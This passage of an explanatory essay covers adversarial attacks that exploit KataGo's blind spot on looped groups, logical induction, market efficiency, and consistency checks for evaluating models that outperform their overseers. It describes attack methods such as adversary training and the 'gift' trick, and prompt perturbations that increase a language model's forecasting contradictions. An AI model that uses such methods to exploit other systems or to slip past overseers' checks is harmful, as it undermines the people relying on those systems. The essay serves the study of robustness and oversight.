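| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
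| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve loops, the attacker sets up a group that will die if KataGo plays sensibly. KataGo then needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It would normally capture one stone in return, but here the superko rule forbids that because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to make a second eye, which makes the group permanently safe.

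Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised, since similar shapes are common in ordinary games and nearly always harmless. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, and this attacker won 56% of games by getting KataGo to build a larger, more oblong loop.

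For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, provided it could search a little. But the next attacker could still beat it, with only 26% as much total training.

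All the attackers in this series used loops, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that people find these differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally easily. KataGo had to learn to defend against each one more or less separately. Wu thinks this is to be expected, because fights over loops can vary in a vast number of ways, such as whether the loop has an eye, how large the eye is and how many liberties each group has.

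In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can travel between distant points in a single layer. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, the new program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits a move and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never encountered the new program but still won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% even when the program used 65,536 visits.

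Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the cause and suggested that self-play is a more likely one. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never explore some kinds of position. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, no longer suspected convolution but thought the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. The transformer also had far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

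*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that another network, which mixes convolution with transformer layers, cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% in a set of 24 games with loops. But KataGo's own repair had also cut the original adversary's wins to almost nothing, until the adversary resumed training, so success against a known attack is weak evidence that a network will resist a new one.

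### Why extra search only partly helps

KataGo does better against most of these attacks when it searches more, but how much better depends on how many moves ahead the danger lies. The gift attack takes two or three moves, so even a modest search often detects it. Capturing a loop can take many more. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the network's evaluations, which still rate the loop as safe. The network also guides which moves the search examines, so the search may spend little time on the moves that would save the loop.

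Search also made the repaired programs harder for people to beat. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the newer attacks by hand. With the gift attack, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network only when the network was limited to one visit per move, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. One of the newer loop attacks worked at 512 visits, but only after more than 20 failures. The version with the larger loop was easier, and Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits on the third try. Tseng and colleagues estimated that this network surpasses the best humans at 64 visits, so all the results except the single-visit win were at superhuman settings.

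To win at 512 visits, Pelrine had to disguise the final threat with a kind of diversion that people fall for too. One move both attacked the loop and threatened to cut off some other stones. KataGo gave up those stones, then played elsewhere when it could still have saved the loop.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. In July 2026 it gained official support for transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, and by September it was using them for self-play. Its training site now lists a transformer as its strongest reliably rated network.

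It is unclear whether these networks still have the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had it, but KataGo's networks were trained on far more data. The official ratings cannot settle the question because they come from games between KataGo's networks, which do not deliberately attack loops. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview adapted from a podcast, Wu includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

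That July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. Shin started each game with two handicap stones, an advantage worth about 17 points. According to the Chinese report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin had five hours a game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns. After losing the first game badly, Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

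Shin does not seem to have used the blind spot. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated corner opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin mostly avoided fighting in the third game and protected the initial lead, and that few people had expected a human to win. So the best human player, playing more or less normally, was roughly a match for KataGo when given two extra stones and much more time. Pelrine had given a version of KataGo nine stones and won. They played different versions under different conditions, but the gap is still a good indication of how much exploiting a single blind spot can help a player.

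### Whether this refutes the argument

Yudkowsky argued that humans should not expect to foresee large errors in a highly optimised agent. The blind spot in Go programs is large, and people can now predict it, but someone who accepts his argument can still reply in several ways.

One reply is that KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from losing, whereas the adversary could play as many games as it needed. Training against any fixed attack took fairly little compute, so an agent that kept learning during the contest might have fixed the weakness before losing many games. The repairs that Tseng and colleagues tested do not entirely settle this, since each time the attacker trained last, against a program that had stopped changing. The researchers suggest that updating the defence along with the attacker might work better. But many programs in use are frozen in the same way, and a person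 who wants to exploit one can choose when to start.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw in the three years or so since KataGo's release, although many people had played against the program and studied its moves. In practice, KataGo may well have been efficient relative to unaided humans during that period, at least for large errors. Finding such an error took another AI system and more than 2,000 days of GPU time.

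In an online discussion of the result, one commenter compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and doubted that a person who then won would really be the one beating Carlsen. Another replied that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found.

The second commenter has the stronger argument if the question is whether people could defend themselves against a dangerous agent, because they would surely use computers. They might not have a copy of the agent to practise on, but a similar program may be enough, since Pelrine's method also worked against Leela Zero and others used it against FineArt. Discovering the method required a computer, but Pelrine did not need one during the games.

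The repairs are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument. KataGo's developers knew about the flaw, wanted to remove it and had examples to train on. Human players can easily explain the danger to a novice. Yet new attacks on loops kept working through a year and a half of repairs. This is evidence against the assumption that an agent can remove an error with little effort if people can describe it. The assumption did hold for two flaws much narrower than the one involving loops. The rule against early passing ended the first attack completely, and Wu says training on hand-picked positions fixed an older weakness in the corner opening that Shin later used.

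KataGo, however, is close to the exception Arbital allows for agents that cannot modify themselves. It also cannot read a description of the attack. A general-purpose agent that could read one might write a few lines of code to count liberties correctly instead of relying on its faulty intuition. None of these experiments tests such an agent, but they do suggest that an agent can be much better than humans at a task and still make large errors in it.

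### Whether any Go program is superhuman

A 2023 forum post argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. One reader objected that this was a problem with KataGo alone, but withdrew the objection after learning that other leading programs also misjudged loops.

The disagreement is mostly about what "superhuman" should mean. If it means beating the best humans in ordinary play, KataGo has been superhuman for years, and Shin's handicap match does not change that. Tseng and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, that nobody can make the program lose through a blunder a human would not make. Every version of KataGo they attacked failed this test.

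Ratings do not help to choose between these standards, because a rating system assumes that players can be ranked in a single order. The original adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which would normally imply a rating about 575 points below ELF's. That is still around professional level if ELF is at least as strong as the best humans. But the adversary loses to weak amateurs, so no single number can describe its strength. Nor does KataGo's rating describe how it will do against someone who knows about loops.

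The argument that KataGo is not superhuman was strongest in early 2023, when an expert could beat a leading bot in nine games out of ten. Pelrine's wins by hand against the December 2023 network were all at 4,096 visits a move or fewer, and some of the attacks took many attempts. The computer attackers did better, and could still win more than half their games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits a move.

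## Logical induction and markets: beliefs that a limited trader cannot profit from

Whether anyone could exploit KataGo depended on their resources, but experiments with such programs only show which opponents have succeeded so far. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The paper proves that a whole class of opponents, traders with limited computing time, cannot exploit this program.

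### Betting on mathematical facts

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. An ideally rational agent must give this a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. If it gave anything else, a bookmaker who knew the digit could offer it a bet it was certain to lose. By this standard every physical agent is exploitable, because someone may always know a mathematical fact that the agent has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weakened the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

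"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal mathematical language has a share, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence a probability of 10% must buy or sell that sentence's shares at 10 cents each. The agent revises its prices once a day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a public list of proved statements. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

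A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the agent's prices. It must decide in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes on day $n$ may grow like $n^2$ or $n^{10}$ but not exponentially. As with the tickets on rain, a trader can profit whenever the prices of A and "not A" do not add up to a dollar, even if it doesn't know what the sentences mean. Researchers have also used this kind of arbitrage to test AI models' forecasts.

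### What counts as exploitation

A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. More exactly, let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases, sales and payments on day $i$, and let $D_n$ be the list of theorems on day $n$. Let $PC(D_n)$ be all the ways of labelling sentences true or false that agree with the list and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the agent if the set

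$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \in PC(D_n) \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound, where $W(\cdot)$ is what the trader's holdings are worth if the labelling $W$ is correct.

Suppose the agent always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the agent. A trader that keeps doubling its stakes to recover its losses does not exploit the agent, because there is no limit to what it might lose. A program that happens to contain the right value of one digit of pi does not exploit the agent either, because it could buy that share at 10 cents and gain 90, but could not keep doing this with other digits.

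A logical inductor is an agent that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any theorem prover, some computer program is a logical inductor.

### How the program sets its prices

The proof gives a procedure:

1. Go through all possible traders one by one. This is possible because a computer can list every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day.
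2. Give each trader copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any case that the theorems still allow.
3. Combine the copies into a single trading firm, starting with one trader and adding another each day. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
4. On day $n$, find prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

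If any trader could exploit the agent, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the other copies in the firm could lose at most $2 in total. But the firm's total gain always stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so no trader can exploit the agent.

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that suitable prices exist. It implies that if we raised the price of every share the firm would buy and lowered the price of every share it would sell, some set of prices would stay the same. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit from either. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

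Brouwer's theorem applies only if the firm's orders never jump when the price changes slightly, so Garrabrant and colleagues require this of every trader. Without the requirement, some sentences would have no stable price, such as "This sentence costs less than 50 cents today." A share in that sentence is worth a dollar if it costs less than 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price, whereas one that switches gradually must reach a price at which it does neither. A logical inductor learns to price such sentences so close to 50 cents that traders can hardly tell which side the price is on.

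### A distant digit of pi

Consider a series of claims that particular digits of pi are 7s, each digit so far along that no trader can calculate it in time. Nobody has proved that such digits are unpredictable, but they seem to be. If so, about one claim in ten will be true, and no trader can pick out a group of claims that are true more or less often than that.

If the agent kept charging 5 cents a share, a trader could buy one share at a time and wait for the prover to settle it. Each share would return 10 cents on average, so a thousand purchases would gain about $50, and the gains would grow without limit. If the agent kept charging 15 cents, the trader could sell instead. The price of later claims must therefore approach 10 cents. Each claim's price stays near that level until the digit is known, then moves to zero or a dollar.

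The agent misprices every one of these claims. Its price is 10 cents too high for nine in ten of them and 90 cents too low for the rest, but the errors have no pattern that a limited trader can use.

Errors can even all go in the same direction for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of claims, with 1 in the first, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and so on. The claims in a group are all true if a distant digit chosen for that group is even, and all false otherwise. A sensible price for each claim is 50 cents. The tenth group has a billion claims, about 90% of all those so far, and if they are true, the agent has underpriced every one. In hindsight the bias is enormous, but no limited trader could have known its direction.

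A logical inductor also learns not to expect its prices to move in any particular direction. If a polynomial-time trader could reliably predict which way they would move, it could buy or sell beforehand and exploit the agent. The inductor's price for a theorem may still jump when it considers a helpful lemma, as in the earlier example.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee concerns an endless series of days, so it does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because any gains traders made in that time, however large, would be finite.

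There is also no general way to calculate how long the agent will take to become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate when the price of any provable sentence would permanently pass any given threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents. Someone could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by comparing its price with these dates while searching for a proof, which Church and Turing showed no program can do for every sentence.

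The known procedure is far too slow to use, partly because it searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal" and present it as a theoretical model. It also can't direct its computation toward a question that matters for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a bounded reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do.

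A trader outside the class may still profit. For example, one with enough time to calculate the distant digits could buy the right shares at 10 cents every time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the definition could use a class other than polynomial-time traders. Limiting traders to a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ would give an agent that runs faster but misses more patterns.

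### Agents that make decisions

A logical inductor only sets prices, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a similar standard for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options. The agent estimates each reward, which lies between 0 and 1, before receiving it. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

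The standard requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing the actions that hypothesis recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions.

Suppose one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it will learn to take the known amount when that amount is more than 0.5 and the digit when the amount is less.

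Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, but none can bid more than it owns. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward the agent gets by following its advice. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from a binary digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance that lets it bid again later. These allowances shrink over time, so the average reward lost by testing bad advice falls towards zero.

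If the agent can always quickly identify an option that guarantees some reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high, even against an opponent who can predict its choices. Suppose the opponent offers a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a box, and puts a reward of 1 in the box only if the agent is going to take the 0.5. The box is then empty whenever the agent opens it, so the agent learns to take the 0.5.

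The protection applies only to the average loss per round. An opponent could gain 1,000 points in the first million rounds and 10,000 in the first hundred million, and keep gaining while the average loss approached zero. The agent also considers only the current reward, so an opponent might offer it something that gives a high reward now but leads to worse choices later.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, the agent cannot work within the same time limit as the hypotheses it must consider. It needs only slightly more computation than they do.

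### Errors an estimator cannot predict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has looked for a related standard that does not depend on traders or a track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the principle of unpredictable errors, under which a program that estimates mathematical quantities should not be able to predict its own errors.

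Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimated total is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which returns it to 90. After all twenty digits, the total is 78. The original guess was 12 too high, but the program had no reason at the time to expect a lower answer.

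One way to formalise the principle is to require that

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

where $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the program's estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$, and $\Pi'$ is a smaller set drawn from $\Pi$. A program that has seen only some of the arguments should expect its estimate after seeing the rest to be the same as its estimate now.

But a program could cheat by detecting questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring that errors average out over many similar problems. In one case, they proved that finding a suitable estimator of a simple form was intractable. In another, an estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative answers for quantities that had to be positive. ARC rejected this version and left open how to formalise the principle.

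An agent could also satisfy the principle while others predicted its errors. Someone who had already worked out the twenty digits would know the guess of 90 was too high. Logical induction is more relevant to exploitation because its definition includes the opponent.

### From the proofs to an actual agent

Logical induction shows that a program can be unexploitable by opponents of limited power while still making countless errors. To conclude that a particular powerful agent is unexploitable by humans, someone would also have to show that its training provides a similar guarantee and that it is already past its large early errors.

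KataGo's losses showed that having more computing power than an opponent is not enough to prevent exploitation. A logical inductor works out how the traders on its list would respond to a price before setting it, but KataGo had no such advance information about an opponent that attacked loops of stones.

Traders in the proof also have no private information, since the agent can see the same theorems. If a person knows something about a company that the agent can't learn, they have an advantage that the proof doesn't cover.

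### Markets and private information

Yudkowsky used financial markets as an analogy for efficient agents. In 1978, the economist Michael Jensen defined a market as efficient with respect to a set of information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on it. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including research and trading. Burton Malkiel's similar 1992 definition, quoted in Franzoni's (2026) university lecture slides, adds that revealing the information to everyone would leave prices unchanged. A market can therefore be efficient with respect to past prices but not with respect to an unannounced merger.

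A market cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. Suppose a thorough study of a company's accounts costs $10,000. If the share price already reflected everything in the accounts, nobody could recover that cost, so nobody would do the study. But then the price could not reflect what was in the accounts. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that prices must stay wrong enough to reward the people who correct them, which they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

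Similarly, an agent that looks for its own errors only when the search is worth the effort will leave some for opponents who can find them with less effort.

### Markets and memory

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines efficiency relative to computing resources. In its model, a market is efficient for traders with a memory of *m* days if no strategy that looks back at most *m* days can make a profit.

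Suppose a price rises by 1 for two days, falls by 1 for two days, and then repeats. A trader who remembers only yesterday's change learns nothing useful. After a rise, the price is equally likely to rise or fall, and the same is true after a fall. But a trader who remembers two days can predict every change:

| Last two changes | Next change |
|---|---|
| Up, up | Down |
| Up, down | Down |
| Down, down | Up |
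| Down, up | Up |

The market is efficient for the first trader and completely predictable to the second, although both see the same prices.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues proved that for any length of memory, some market is efficient for traders with that memory but not for those who remember one more day. In an example for two-day memory, the first three daily price changes are random, each +1 or −1, and the fourth is their product. A trader who remembers only two of the first three changes can't predict the fourth better than chance, while one who remembers all three can predict it exactly.

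Using a longer memory of past prices takes more computation. If each day's price can only rise or fall, there are about a thousand possible histories of ten days and about a million of twenty. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) argues that finding the best strategy becomes exponentially harder as memory grows, and so connects market efficiency to P versus NP.

Traders with short memories can also create opportunities for others. In the model, correctly predicting a rise makes that rise smaller, because the trader's purchases use up some of the profit. In the repeating pattern −2, 2, −2, 2, 2, 2, a trader with two days' memory can profit only by buying after a rise followed by a fall, since another rise always comes next. These purchases shrink two of the rises in each cycle, so the pattern becomes −2, 1, −2, 1, 2, 2.

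Before these trades, someone with three days' memory could predict four of the six changes but had even odds on the other two, because both followed a rise of 2, a fall of 2 and a rise of 2. After them, the rises come in two sizes, so the same person can tell the two situations apart and predict all six changes. Hasanhodzic and colleagues proved that in some markets, a trader with a long memory can profit more after a short-memory trader has acted than after another long-memory trader has.

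*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) similarly argues that a market's efficiency depends on the models its traders use, and that a trader who wants to beat the market must also model the other traders. A price pattern that nobody can exploit now may therefore become exploitable when other traders change their strategies, even if nobody gains memory or computing power.

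## Contradiction checks: finding errors in models that outperform their judges

A trader can profit from contradictory prices without knowing which of them is wrong. Similarly, people overseeing a model that outperforms them at a task may be unable to tell which of its answers are right, but they can still see when two answers cannot both be right.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related that way too. For example, a football team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure would prove that at least one of the two forecasts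 is wrong, though not which.

### Chess positions that should have equal evaluations

Some pairs of chess positions must have the same value, even if nobody knows what it is. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four kinds of these pairs, using 400 visits per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to 1.

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Differed by over 0.05 | Differed by over 0.5 |
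|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in 0.09% of 200,000 boards, or about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner could see that the two estimates conflict even without being able to find the checkmate.

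Searching with eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The researchers also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. With 1,600 visits, this found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also failed some tests of every kind.

These errors would seldom help a human opponent, who would have to steer the game into one of the rare positions where they occur. Knowing about them is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular evaluation.

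### Forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, language models that newer ones have long since overtaken, on questions about the future. They used four relations:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, for example.
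- The two ways of calculating the probability that A and B both happen must agree, so $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. This follows from Bayes' rule.

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the first three relations in 11% to 16% of tests and the fourth in 59%. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. When the researchers repeated questions with identical wording, they found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

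In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pair of decisions, even if they disagreed about who should get bail.

Another model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. But the researchers also looked inside the model to find the fact it gave the most weight, and rewording that fact reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

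### Turning a contradiction into a sure profit

Suppose A and B are candidates in an election that only one person can win. A model gives a probability of 0.5 that A wins, 0.4 that B wins and 0.7 that either A or B wins. The last probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.9.

At these prices, a trader sells the model a one-dollar ticket on A for 50 cents and one on B for 40 cents, and buys one on "A or B" from it for 70 cents. This leaves the trader with 20 cents before the election.

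| Result | Trader pays out | Trader receives | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| B wins | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Neither wins | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |

The profit measures the size of the contradiction, but it does not show which probability is wrong. If the true probabilities of A, B and "A or B" are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the model is wrong only about A. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it is wrong only about "A or B".

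Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit to compare contradictions of ten different kinds. Their version assumes that prices move as the trader buys. A trader who moves an event's price from $p$ to $p'$ gains $\ln(p'/p)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln((1-p')/(1-p))$ if it doesn't, and either figure can be negative. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

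$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1, which gives a profit of about 1 cent. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they give nearly 6 cents because the measure weights errors more heavily when a forecast is close to certainty.

Paleka and colleagues counted a contradiction as a failure if it was worth at least 1 cent. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of pairs of opposite questions from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

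### Contradictions as a guide to accuracy

Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until the outcome is known, but overseers can see contradictions between forecasts immediately. Contradictions would be more useful to them if they also indicated which models were accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues compared models' contradictions with their Brier scores on questions that already had answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

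Models with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores. For all ten checks together, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The best single check compared the probability of "P and Q" with the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P. Its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The check on opposite questions was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

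The correlation is based on only a few models, and part of it may arise because better models tend to do better at everything. Errors on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, though somewhat less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) is a newer comparison of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model was asked for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Andrews and Sarkar put 14 related questions to the model in separate sessions, then calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning per dollar staked. In the election example, the trader stakes three dollars to win 20 cents, or about 6.7 cents per dollar. Here, the models' average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The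 ranking by profit closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91, although the Brier scores differed little.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Its contradictions grew when they added irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as a mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. An opponent could easily add such remarks.

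### Why separate sessions matter

To collect these profits, an opponent would need a model that would trade at its stated probabilities. Stable answers would also help. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, so a person could find a contradiction in one set of sessions and bet on it in the next.

But the contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single session. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an agent can easily remove a contradiction that people can foresee, at least when it sees all the relevant questions together. An opponent would have to keep the bets separate, perhaps by trading with copies of the model that share no memory.

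The people who run a model are in a better position because they decide what each session contains. They can ask separate copies related questions and compare the answers, even if a single copy would have made its answers agree after seeing all the questions.

### Easy questions and reliable answers

The simplest check is to ask the same question again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming.

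The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family reliably, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four attempts. The same five models did this for 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. They passed every family when a single success in four attempts was enough, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it consistently.

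If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Someone who knew which families could predict where a model was likely to fail, though not on which attempt.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions include images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. More reasoning also helped much less with visual tasks than with text. Someone looking for a weakness in these models would therefore do better to start with questions that include images.

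Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the test does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. In general,

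$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

where the bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. A model that answers 100 and 120 equally often has a bias of 10 and a variance of 100, so its average squared error is 200.

Someone who knows about the first model's bias can win every time by betting that the right answer is below the model's. The second model is much harder to exploit, because nobody knows beforehand whether its next answer will be too high or too low.

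An overseer has the opposite difficulty. Asking the second model the same question repeatedly soon reveals its errors, and averaging its answers gives 100. The first model looks reliable because it answers 110 every time. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly at random 20% of the time, five separate attempts have a 67% chance of including a disagreement. But if it gives the same wrong answer every time, repetition won't reveal the error.

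Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error comes from variance. They call this share "error-incoherence", but it is unrelated to whether a model's probabilities are coherent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge and software repair, usually with at least 30 attempts per task.

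The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the rise, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median were about as successful as the others, but variance made up more of their error.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of errors due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

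These results give some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that the errors remaining in stronger agents will be hard to predict. But the tasks all had clear goals. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, the resulting bias could dominate as the model's other errors shrink. KataGo's blind spot is a large bias in a very strong program.

An agent can reduce its variance by making several attempts and averaging them. With one of the OpenAI models, averaging 32 answers cut the variance to about 1/32 of its original value and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder when the agent acts in the world, because it often cannot undo an action and try again. An opponent who can keep trying may then need only one lucky attempt to succeed.

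### Errors that pass every check

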